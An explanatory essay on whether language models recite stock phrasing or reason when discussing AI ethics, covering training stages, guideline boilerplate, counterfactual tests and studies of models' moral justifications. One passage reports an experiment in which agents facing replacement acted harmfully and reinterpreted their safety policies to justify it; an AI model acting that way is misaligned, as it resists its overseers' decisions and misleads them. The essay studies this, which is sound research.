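# Reciting and reasoning when language models discuss AI ethics and their own safety

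## How language models learn to talk about ethics and AI safety

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them questions about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether a hospital should buy a diagnostic tool, whether an employer may screen applicants by algorithm, or whether the assistant itself is safe. The answers are usually fluent. But companies, governments and academics have published the same few points on these subjects many times, so a model could produce a respectable answer based only on the topic, not the specific question.

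A language model *recites* when it answers with familiar wording or a familiar verdict because the topic calls it up, without using the facts of the case, even if it doesn't copy word for word. It *reasons* when it reaches an answer through the considerations that bear on the case, so that the answer changes when they change. The same model may well do both, depending on the question, and its training encourages both.

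### From web text to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web, from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty. Suppose the words "AI should be fair, accountable and" occur a thousand times in the text and "transparent" follows nine hundred times. The model gets the lowest average penalty on those passages by giving "transparent" a probability of 0.9. It can learn to do this without understanding what transparency would require of a particular hospital.

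The same penalty can also favour reasoning. In a court judgment or a worked case study, the last paragraphs depend on facts from the first ones, so a model that tracks those facts will predict the ending better than one that has learned only the conventions of the genre. What a model learns about AI ethics in pretraining should therefore depend on how people write about it, particularly how often their conclusions follow from the details of a case.

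*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training pipeline for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. A shorter stage, called midtraining, added 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. These two stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If given an ethics question, it might answer it or write four more questions in the style of an exam paper.

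Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the text of sample conversations where the assistant behaves as the developer wants. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. Developers then train the model on preferences. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 pairs of answers and a method called direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. Other developers train a second model to predict what human raters will approve and use its scores as a reward. Still others have a model grade the answers against written principles, an approach that Anthropic named constitutional AI.

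Training on human ratings could teach a model to give stock answers. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about facial recognition in a school. One recommends weighing privacy, fairness and human oversight. The other advises the school to drop the plan because the vendor keeps pupils' images for five years. The second is more useful if it is right, but the rater has to read the vendor's terms to find out, and may dislike being told what to do. The rater can approve the first without checking anything. If raters favour general replies over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to give them. A written principle that favours "concern for fairness" has a similar weakness, since a grader may accept the word "fairness" as proof of the concern. This is an inference from how the reward works. Raters who know the subject could just as well prefer the specific reply, and the same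 training would then reward reasoning.

Post-training also covers some ethical subjects much less than others. Tice and colleagues point out that their safety examples dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, not with risks such as deception or power-seeking by the model itself. On questions about those risks, a model may have to rely mostly on what it learned in pretraining.

### Model specifications and synthetic documents

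Several developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their model should behave and why. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the differences between the two to a disagreement over whether to give a model clear rules or cultivate values and judgment that it can apply in new situations. Developers usually instil either by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which the assistant acts as the document prescribes.

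Developers can also use synthetic document training. The developer has a model write many articles, stories or papers that state chosen facts or values, then trains on them much as it would on web text. Li and colleagues did this after pretraining and before fine-tuning, using documents that discussed a model specification. In a toy experiment, they wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed the taste to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

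The cheese conversations alone could not have determined which value a model would learn. Two models can learn the same answers and then apply different preferences to the next subject, which makes it hard to infer a model's values from its approved answers. Synthetic documents can supply the reasons missing from the conversations, but they also give the model much more wording to draw on. A model that explains itself in the terms of its specification may therefore have learned the reasons or only the wording.

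In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested models in scenarios where an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm to prevent it. After training on a specification of bare rules, some models invoked their own safety policies while acting against them, reinterpreting the policies to justify the harmful act. The rate of this "policy misuse" was 20% for Qwen2.5-32B. It fell to 12% when the specification broke the rules into more detailed sub-rules, and to 2% when it included the reasons for the rules.

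### The ethics text a model meets

Guidelines are the most obvious source of stock phrasing. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped 84 documents in which companies, research institutes and public bodies had issued principles and guidelines for ethical AI. They found that the documents converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy, but that the issuers disagreed substantially about what the principles mean, why they matter and how to put them into practice. According to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), no single principle appeared in all the documents.

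In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a later, larger and more critical review, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) assembled 200 documents and judged most of them "superficial and generic" on practical application. The journal version classes 96% of the documents as normative, meaning that they lay down principles or recommendations, and says only 2% offer practical tools. Fairness means AI providing opportunities for all in one document and AI not doing unjust harm in another. To describe each principle, the reviewers counted recurring word sequences, such as four-word sequences in 137 descriptions of privacy. They also reported counts from earlier reviews. Transparency appeared in 86% of the 84 documents in one review and privacy in 56%, while fairness appeared in all 36 prominent documents chosen by another team and privacy in 97%.

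These documents are close to ideal material for recitation by a system that learns by prediction, because their vocabulary is steady and they contain few worked applications from which it could learn anything else. The sample is limited because the team could read only five languages and almost two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019. Official writing on the subject has continued, and the OECD's (2025) policy database includes initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

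Researchers have produced a second body of ethics text about their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. The average statement ran to 169 words, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to more than 4,300. Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety came up repeatedly. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", and among theory papers the share was 25%. Jessica Hullman co-wrote two studies of the statements. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), she gives her impression, rather than a count, that many were "fairly vacuous", mentioning privacy or fairness without really engaging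 with existing research.

Many authors did not know how to write a broader impact statement. In the survey behind *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), 92% of respondents said that example statements would have helped them most. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, and answers to the checklist can be generic or specific even within one paper. In *ARA* (2026), a paper about automated checks of whether research can be reproduced, the answer on the code of ethics is "We have reviewed and followed the NeurIPS Code of Ethics", which would suit any submission, while the next answer discusses what automation could do to overburdened peer review and would suit very few. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides generic text itself. Its 2026 call for papers offers a two-sentence statement, ending "none of which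 we feel must be specifically highlighted here", that authors may use verbatim where the impacts are well established.

Mandatory ethics statements seem to produce compliance more readily than thought. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared two music conferences. At the one that required a statement, 49 of 50 AI papers had one, and many were a single paragraph that followed the exact wording of the guidelines. At the other, where statements were optional, only 37 of 133 papers had one, but 29 of those discussed possible ethical implications. The comparison is rough, since authors at the conference that required statements often discussed ethics elsewhere in the paper.

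*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers about which a reviewer for ICLR, another large AI conference, had raised an ethical concern. All had then been rejected or withdrawn, and their authors later released them again. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed how they wrote about it. The study misses projects that authors abandoned because of the concern, so it may understate the effect of review. Still, training on this literature will often expose a model to ethical language that made no difference to the work it accompanied.

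Such texts make up very little of a training corpus, though. All the NeurIPS statements together come to about 320,000 words, roughly a millionth of a corpus of 500 billion tokens. The statements are better evidence of how people write in this genre than of where a model learned it. If guideline phrasing strongly influences models, it presumably does so through the many news stories, company pages and course notes that repeat it.

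Writing about dangerous AI is a different genre with its own formulas. It ranges from technical papers on models that deceive their developers to films and novels about hostile machines. A keyword filter that Tice and colleagues built to catch discussion of AI, fictional or not, flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. Scholarly papers also refer to fiction. In the sample of Chinese papers used in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, 37 referred to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from short stories, nearly as many as the 40 that referred to the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A model asked whether it would resist being switched off has therefore been trained on many versions of that scene, including some in which the machine resists and some in which it doesn't.

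Language models now write some of the text that new models learn from. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that the share of machine-altered text at the 2024 ICLR conference ranged from about 7% to about 21%, depending on the research area. Academic conferences are not typical of the web, so these figures do not show how common such text is there. If machine-written text about ethics is also common on the web, new models are learning the stock answers partly from older ones.

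### What a boilerplate answer looks like

*Boilerplate* is stock text that would fit almost any case. In an invented example, a housing association asks whether it should let a model rank applicants for flats. The model learned from ten years of decisions, and for the first six years staff gave preference to people with relatives in the neighbourhood. The table splits a typical reply, also invented, into sentences.

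| Sentence of the reply | Would it fit another case? |
|---|---|
| Using AI to allocate housing raises important ethical questions. | Yes, with another word for "housing" |
| AI can make decisions faster and more consistent, but it can also reproduce biases in historical data. | Yes |
| Because staff once favoured applicants with local relatives, the model may have learned that preference. | No |
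| The association should be transparent with applicants about how the system works. | Yes, with other nouns |
| Regular audits can help to ensure fairness across different groups. | Yes |
| A human should always make the final decision. | Yes |
| With the right safeguards, AI can be a valuable tool for good. | Yes |

Six of the seven sentences would apply equally well to a bank or a court, and would not need to change if the staff had drawn lots. None of them is bad advice in general. The other sentence, the third, mentions a fact from the question but does not use it. Using it might mean asking who lost out under the old preference (probably families new to the area), or whether the last four years of records are enough to train a model on their own.

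### Who could be misled

One worry is that a user with a particular decision to make will take a fluent reply as a sign that the model has weighed the facts, and will act on the advice. This does harm when the facts should have changed that advice but did not. A housing association that already knows about audits and oversight learns nothing from the reply above, and may believe that somebody has checked its plan.

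The other worry concerns developers. Suppose a model says during testing that it would accept being shut down and would never deceive its overseers. A developer who treats this as evidence of the model's values is assuming that the words come from whatever will govern its actions. But a model that had only learned what assistants say on the subject would give the same reply, a difficulty called the facsimile problem. The stakes are higher here because the developer may relax other precautions in response to the answer.

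Some of these claims have stronger support than others. Reviewers have counted the vocabulary that the guidelines share, and the cheese experiment did produce different values from identical fine-tuning. But we can only guess how much guideline-style prose is in the training data of commercial models, since their developers seldom publish that data. The idea that raters prefer safe, general replies is also a guess. It is plausible that users are misled, but studies of training text cannot establish this because it is a claim about people. The weakest assumption is that a generic answer shows an absence of reasoning, since careful reasoning about different cases can lead to the same answer.

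## What would tell reciting from reasoning

A single answer seldom shows whether a model recited it or reasoned carefully, because both can produce the same words. The difference would show in how the model answered a different question, so most of the tests researchers have proposed compare a model's answers to several related questions.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In a *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence, a distinction that much recent work relies on. A model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." He objects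 that some researchers have credited models with moral expertise because their advice was plausible. The difference between performance and competence would matter a good deal to a hospital considering using a model to allocate organs.

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. Noam Chomsky used them to separate a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. When a person chats fluently in Portuguese, we readily infer that they know Portuguese. Freire and colleagues think the same inference from performance to competence is unsafe for language models, because a good answer to a moral question might only reproduce patterns from the training text.

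This is the facsimile problem, and papers give different accounts of what the imitation lacks. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a gap in process, in that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that whatever produced a moral answer resembles the reasoning shown in it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a lack of stable commitments. Unstable commitments should show up as inconsistency across many questions, but a perfectly consistent model could still have the wrong process.

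Existing tests are poorly suited to telling reciting from reasoning. Psychologists and philosophers wrote most of them for people, and models have probably read the questions along with the published commentary. Haas and colleagues want new, adversarial questions that a model cannot answer well by guessing what is expected. One example involves artificial insemination and a man who ends up as half-brother to the child he is raising. Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides in *Moral evaluations* give a similar pair of cases. In both, a man is infertile and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent.

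Both versions have the same family tree, so a model that reacts to its resemblance to incest would condemn both, while one that weighs consent and deception should judge them differently. But the versions differ in the physical act, the secrecy and the consent, so a model could also judge them differently by reacting to the sex alone. A stricter test would change one of these at a time.

Haas and colleagues also propose running each scenario with different wording and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They would also vary both relevant and irrelevant details of a case. For example, a lie to a spouse is easier to excuse if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week should make no difference. They do not think a clever test can avoid the problem of moral disagreement between cultures, and suggest that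 evaluators may need different standards for different places. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Reasoning or reciting in arithmetic

The idea of altering a task to expose a memorised answer started outside ethics. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in a familiar version and a "counterfactual" version that changed one of the usual assumptions. For example, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in a chess task, and numbered list positions from 1 instead of 0 in a programming task. If the two versions are equally hard, a model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well on both.

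Addition in base 9 is the clearest example. A column carries at nine instead of the usual ten, so 27 + 35 makes 63 instead of 62. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, if slowly. GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in ordinary base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check that the model could interpret the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number that follows a given one in base 9. It got 90% of those right, so misinterpreting the instruction explains only a small part of the gap.

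The pattern of errors suggests that GPT-4 was relying on memory. It did better in base 8 than in base 9, and better in base 16 than in base 11. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing. With four-digit sums, its accuracy fell to 83.4% in base 10 and to 14.6% in base 9. But 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its score on two-digit sums in base 9 to 88.4%, so the model was evidently able to do most of these sums but did not do so by default. Similarly, a model that scores low on an unfamiliar moral case could be able to reason about it but not do so by default.

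These figures are for models from early 2023 and don't show what current models can do, but the method is less dated.

### Ethics has no answer key

Current models can certainly reason, because they have proved a conjecture that had no existing proof to recite. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which dates from the late 1970s. Under this conjecture, computing the permanent of a grid of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing its close relative, the determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both results in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument.

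A few days earlier, Aaronson had reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Anthropic models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The title refers to "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 to warn against inferring understanding from fluent text. Freire and colleagues point out that the phrase never meant that models have no learned structure at all. Still, anyone who says that language models can only recite has to explain how they produced this proof.

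It doesn't follow that models reason about ethics. In mathematics, a developer can limit rewards to proofs that a checker accepts, so text that merely sounds like a proof gets no reward. Ethics has no such checker. The nearest equivalent is a rater, who may approve a stock answer. A model could therefore be capable of reasoning but have had little training that requires it on moral questions.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. Most of the papers compared the models' answers with a "ground truth", even though reasonable people hold different moral views. The vast majority also used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. This makes recitation easier, because a short vignette about consent and harm already contains most of the words needed to answer it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov,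 Hendy and colleagues) found that several models did worse when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones.

One alternative is to grade the considerations in an answer instead of its verdict. MoReBench does this for a set of moral dilemmas, using philosophers' lists of what a good analysis should cover. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think that leading models' poor scores on it are misleading. On 100 of the dilemmas, three leading models' ordinary answers scored between 68% and 72% against the philosophers' lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the lists themselves, the models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. The models could therefore produce, on request, considerations that they had left out of their answers.

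The small models' scores make this result harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86% of the philosophers' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. If a model this small can roughly match the leading ones at listing considerations, then either the automated judge scored too generously or listing requires little thought about the particular case, since considerations such as family duties and privacy come up in many dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Listing mainly tests the first two, but a reciting model is more likely to fail at the third.

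Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested a minimum condition for weighing that can be checked without agreeing on the right answers. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. If it judges C worse than A, no ranking by wrongness could have produced its choices. They asked five models to pick the worse of two violations, such as physical harm and disloyalty, over 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking under the weakest standard, that the model favour the higher-ranked option at least half the time. Only eight sets did when the standard was nine times in ten.

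Averages hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's results, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation. For three of those four, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets. A summary such as "the model puts care first" could describe an average that doesn't match any set of the model's choices.

Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes and took each choice from the probabilities of the first token, so the same models might do better if they could reason before answering. They acknowledge that passing the test would not prove much either. A model that had only memorised "physical harm is worst, disloyalty is least bad" would never produce a circular ranking.

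### A triage system and its doctors

In an invented case, a hospital asks whether doctors should be able to overrule the software that sorts its emergency patients by urgency. The software alone puts 4% of patients in the wrong category, compared with 6% when doctors can overrule it.

A recited answer recommends human oversight for safety and accountability without addressing the figures, in which oversight comes with 200 extra errors for every 10,000 patients. It may quote a number without using it, as in "given the 4% error rate, human oversight is essential", which would read just as well with 1% or 20%.

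A reasoned answer has to address the increase in errors. It might conclude that the doctors should stop overruling the software. It might also still favour oversight, because the errors may differ in kind. Suppose that 100 of the software's 400 errors leave a seriously ill patient waiting, and that with doctors involved only 40 of the 600 do. Oversight would then mean 260 more patients seen too early but 60 fewer seriously ill patients left waiting, which many people would think worthwhile. Or the comparison may be unfair, because the 6% comes from a hospital with more difficult patients. The answer could also propose letting doctors raise a patient's urgency but not lower it.

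A reasoned answer and a recited one may both recommend oversight, so the verdict alone cannot tell them apart, but a follow-up question can. If the hospital corrects the second figure from 6% to 2%, that figure no longer needs explaining away. The reasoned answer should then change its argument, even though its recommendation stays the same, while the recited answer can stay exactly as it was.

### Invariance and sensitivity

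This suggests two measurements, which are simplest to make with pairs of yes-or-no questions. The questions in a rewording pair differ only in wording or format, while those in a changed-fact pair differ in a fact that ought to reverse the verdict. For example, almost everyone would let the doctors overrule the software if this lowered the error rate from 4% to 2%, and almost nobody would if it raised the rate to 40%.

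Invariance, I, is the share of rewording pairs on which the model gives the same verdict twice. Sensitivity, S, is the share of changed-fact pairs on which its verdict changes. (In a fuller test, a suitable change in the reasons would count too.)

Neither number is enough by itself. A model that always recommends oversight has I = 1, so it looks perfectly reliable if the testers only reword their questions. A model that answers at random has S = 0.5, so it appears to respond to half of the changed facts. I + S − 1 is zero for both models. It is also zero for any model that answers yes with a fixed probability p, whatever the question, because such a model gives the same verdict twice with probability p² + (1 − p)² and different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which add up to 1.

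| How the model answers | I | S | I + S − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| By coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes 90% of the time, whatever the question | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |
| By the facts, whatever the wording | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By the wording, whatever the facts | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The index I + S − 1 is an illustration, not an established measure. It equals S − (1 − I), the rate at which the verdict changes when the facts change minus the rate at which it changes when only the wording does.

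With only 20 pairs of each kind, a coin-flipping model would score 0.2 or more on this test about 13% of the time, so a serious test needs hundreds of each. A model that got every verdict backwards would score a perfect 1, so testers must also check the direction of each change. They can often do this without an answer key, because people who disagree about whether triage needs doctors can still agree that a higher error rate with doctors weakens the case for requiring them.

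Most studies of this kind use general moral dilemmas, but the method also applies to AI ethics. Published AI guidelines share so much vocabulary that a model reciting them should give very steady answers. It could therefore do well on invariance without reasoning, so the changed-fact pairs matter more on this subject.

Questions about the model itself are harder to pair up. Suppose a model is asked whether it would accept being shut down by the company that runs it, then whether it would accept the same from an intruder with a stolen password, and it says yes both times. Some developers would want a different answer to the second question, while others would want their model to accept any shutdown. Testers therefore have to decide what the model ought to do before they can count an unchanged answer against it.

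### People also learn their ethics from others

Children pick up moral rules from their parents, and philosophy students learn arguments from books. If learning from other people's words made an answer mere recitation, hardly anyone would have reasoned about ethics. A student whose question appears in Moore and Gottlieb's slides similarly asks what the tests could prove if we held humans to the same standard.

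The objection is right about where the principles come from, but a principle's origin does not settle whether someone is reasoning with it. A nurse who learned in a lecture that patients can refuse treatment is reasoning with that rule if she notices that a particular patient is too confused to understand the refusal. The same should apply to a model that learned the rule from web pages.

The objection is also a reason to try the test questions on people. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons, but they note that order affects human moral choices too. A failure that people share is poor evidence that a model lacks something people have, though it may still be a good reason not to let the model allocate organs. Wu and colleagues suspected that people would cope with unfamiliar versions of their tasks given enough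 time, but did not test this.

But the objection does not show that equal scores mean the same thing for a model and a person. A student who handles a new dilemma well has probably not read a thousand close variants of it, but a model may have, so unfamiliar cases matter more for models than for people. Freire and colleagues also mention a stronger sense of moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. By that definition, current models lack moral competence, however good their answers are. A hospital that wants advice on triage can leave this question open, since it only needs the advice to depend on the right facts.

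### From copied sentences to abstract patterns

A second objection is that reciting and reasoning are not separate. Wu and colleagues say they "can co-exist in a continuum". The models in their study usually did better than chance on the unfamiliar tasks, and models that were good at the familiar version of a task tended to be better at the unfamiliar version too.

Moral answers vary in the same way. Copied sentences are at one end. Templates come next, such as "using AI to allocate housing raises important ethical questions", which work for any noun. Abstract patterns are further along, such as the idea that those who bear a risk should have a say in it. A model that applies this pattern when it fits the facts, and only then, is reasoning by any useful definition, even if the pattern appeared thousands of times in its training text.

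This seems correct, so a more useful question is how far a case can move from the familiar ones before the model's answer stops following the facts. Asking whether the model reasons about ethics is often too coarse. In the triage case, a model reciting a template about the importance of oversight would give the same answer at any error rate, even 40%. A model applying a slightly more abstract rule, "choose the option with fewer errors", would respond to the figures and do well on many changed-fact pairs. But it would also remove the doctors and leave 60 more seriously ill patients waiting, because the rule counts errors and ignores their effect on the patient.

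## What the wording of models' moral justifications shows

Models usually give reasons for their moral verdicts, and researchers can easily collect thousands of these justifications and count what they contain. A model that recites should bring up the same principles whatever the case, and its reasons may not fit its choice. Researchers have found both signs, but each has other possible explanations.

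### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg judged people's moral development by the reasons they gave for an answer, not by the answer itself. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages. The "pre-conventional" stages (1 and 2) concern punishment and self-interest, the "conventional" stages (3 and 4) social expectations and rules, and the "post-conventional" stages (5 and 6) abstract principles that can override a rule.

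Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, applied this scheme to 13 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. They used six dilemmas: Heinz, a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They posed each one in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to think step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then sorted the more than 600 answers by stage. In the table, the percentages come from the paper and the example reasons are invented.

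| Stage | What the reason appeals to | Example | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | Heinz would go to prison. | about 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Self-interest | Heinz needs his wife at home. | about 10% | 1% |
| 3 | Social expectations | A good husband would do it. | about 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Rules | Theft is illegal, and the law applies to everyone. | about 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Abstract principles | The right to life comes before the right to property. | about 15% | 55% |
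| 6 | Universal ethics | Anyone, in any position, would have to put the life first. | about 5% | 31% |

Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage hardly depended on the dilemma, ranging from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Asking for a philosopher's answer raised it from 5.20 to 5.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. Model size made little difference either. Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17, and GPT-4o averaged 5.22.

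Some models also gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was largest in three mid-sized models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and smallest in large models trained specifically to reason. Across all the models, reasons and choices were still fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

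Kasat and colleagues call their explanation *moral ventriloquism*. Post-training rewards answers that invoke rights and universal principles, so a model learns how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that produces it in people. They regard the high-stage language as an established finding, but they hypothesize that no moral reasoning lies behind it and say that confirming this would take evidence from inside the models.

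### Problems with the ventriloquism argument

It is hard to see why a model that really reasons about morality should follow the human path, as the argument assumes, with small models at low stages and larger models at higher ones. Children start with punishment and self-interest because of what they have experienced and can understand, whereas a language model learns from text written mostly by adults, some of them philosophers discussing these same dilemmas. The absence of low stages in small models therefore reflects where their principles came from and doesn't show whether they reason with them.

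Kasat and colleagues also go too far when they call the models' answers to different dilemmas "logically indistinguishable". A stage is a very coarse summary of an answer. "Heinz may steal, because life outweighs property" and "the doctor must tell the truth, because patients have a right to decide" could both be stage 5, yet they rely on different facts and recommend different things. The models' choices also depended on the dilemma, as they nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases and nearly always followed it in the doctor case.

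The statistic behind the claim doesn't support it either. Kasat and colleagues report intraclass correlations above 0.90, but they use a version that treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, and is unaffected by any difference between dilemmas that all the models share. If every model scored one stage higher on the trolley dilemma than on the stolen food dilemma, the correlation would not fall.

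The scoring is another weakness, because the judges were language models too. Kasat and colleagues compared three of them, whose average scores were close together (5.35, 5.42 and 5.47), but they did not check the stages against human scorers. If post-training leads models to rate talk of universal principles highly, all three judges may overrate it in the same way. Kasat and colleagues argue that uniform inflation could not explain the consistency between dilemmas, because it would raise the scores without making them more alike. But the scale stops at 6, so if a judge pushes every answer towards the top, scores have little room to differ between dilemmas.

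Moral decoupling compares a model's reasons with its own choice, which seems like more direct evidence, but it requires the researchers to assign a stage to the choice, and Kohlberg's scheme classifies reasons. Two people can both refuse to steal the drug, one out of fear of prison and the other out of respect for a principle. The study's charts label rule-breaking as the "principled" choice, so a model that tells a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's autonomy would seem to be acting below the level of its reasons. Some of the decoupling may be real, but this measure can't distinguish it from principled rule-following.

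There is also little evidence that post-training is the cause. Kasat and colleagues use Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained for programming, as a partial control, and say that it had a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stage scores. But its average stage score in their results is 5.33, which is higher than GPT-4o's and higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of nearly the same size from the same developer. A better test would score the same model before and after post-training.

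Finally, some of the numbers conflict. Kasat and colleagues measured the distance between the models' stages and people's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, this is H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. One chart gives the models a range of about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts all of them above 0.60, with a mean of 0.71. The percentages in the table above give about 0.36 for the pooled answers. An average over separate models can be higher than the pooled figure, but the two charts' ranges cannot both be right. The overall results also put 14% of answers below stage 5, while a breakdown by model puts almost none there. Either way, the models score well above the human figures, but it is unclear by how much.

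Nearly every model, including a small one, writes about moral dilemmas in the language of rights and principles. Using this language is therefore not evidence that a model is morally competent or that it is reciting.

### Reasons given before and after a choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested models on 640 versions of the trolley problem, asking for reasons before the choice and, separately, after it. In each version, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must decide which of two groups to save. The groups differed in size, age, gender, fitness or social status.

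A judge model labelled the reasons using a list of 16 types. Eight types were consequentialist, or about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological, or about duties and rules, such as treating all lives as equal. Samway and colleagues checked a sample of the labels against human ones and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). They then scored each answer's reasons from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist), giving earlier reasons more weight. An answer that first mentions the number of lives, with weight 1, and then equality, with weight ½, would score roughly (1 − ½)/(1 + ½), or 0.33.

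The average was 0.05 when models reasoned first and 0.23 when they explained afterwards. The first figure is almost exactly balanced and, if anything, leans towards outcomes, so it doesn't support the statement in Samway and colleagues' abstract that chains of thought "tend to favor deontological principles". The shift towards outcomes in the later explanations is better supported.

Whether models reasoned before or after choosing changed their decisions as well as their reasons. When the groups were unequal, models saved the larger one 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they chose first, so the two sets of reasons often defended different choices. A model that has just saved one doctor instead of five criminals can't cite the number of lives, but it may well cite the doctor's future patients, which counts as an outcome. This makes it harder to conclude that models decide by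 habit and then invent a respectable reason, though Samway and colleagues suggest something like this. A fair comparison would look only at cases where the model made the same choice in both orders.

The figures also show that the label given to a justification may reveal little about the decision. When models reasoned before choosing, they talked more about duties and also saved more people. These results are compatible because "every life counts equally" is on the list of duties and is also a good reason to save five people instead of one. In general, the reasons models gave before choosing correlated more closely with their choices than the reasons they gave afterwards. Finding out whether the earlier reasons cause the choices would take measurements inside the model.

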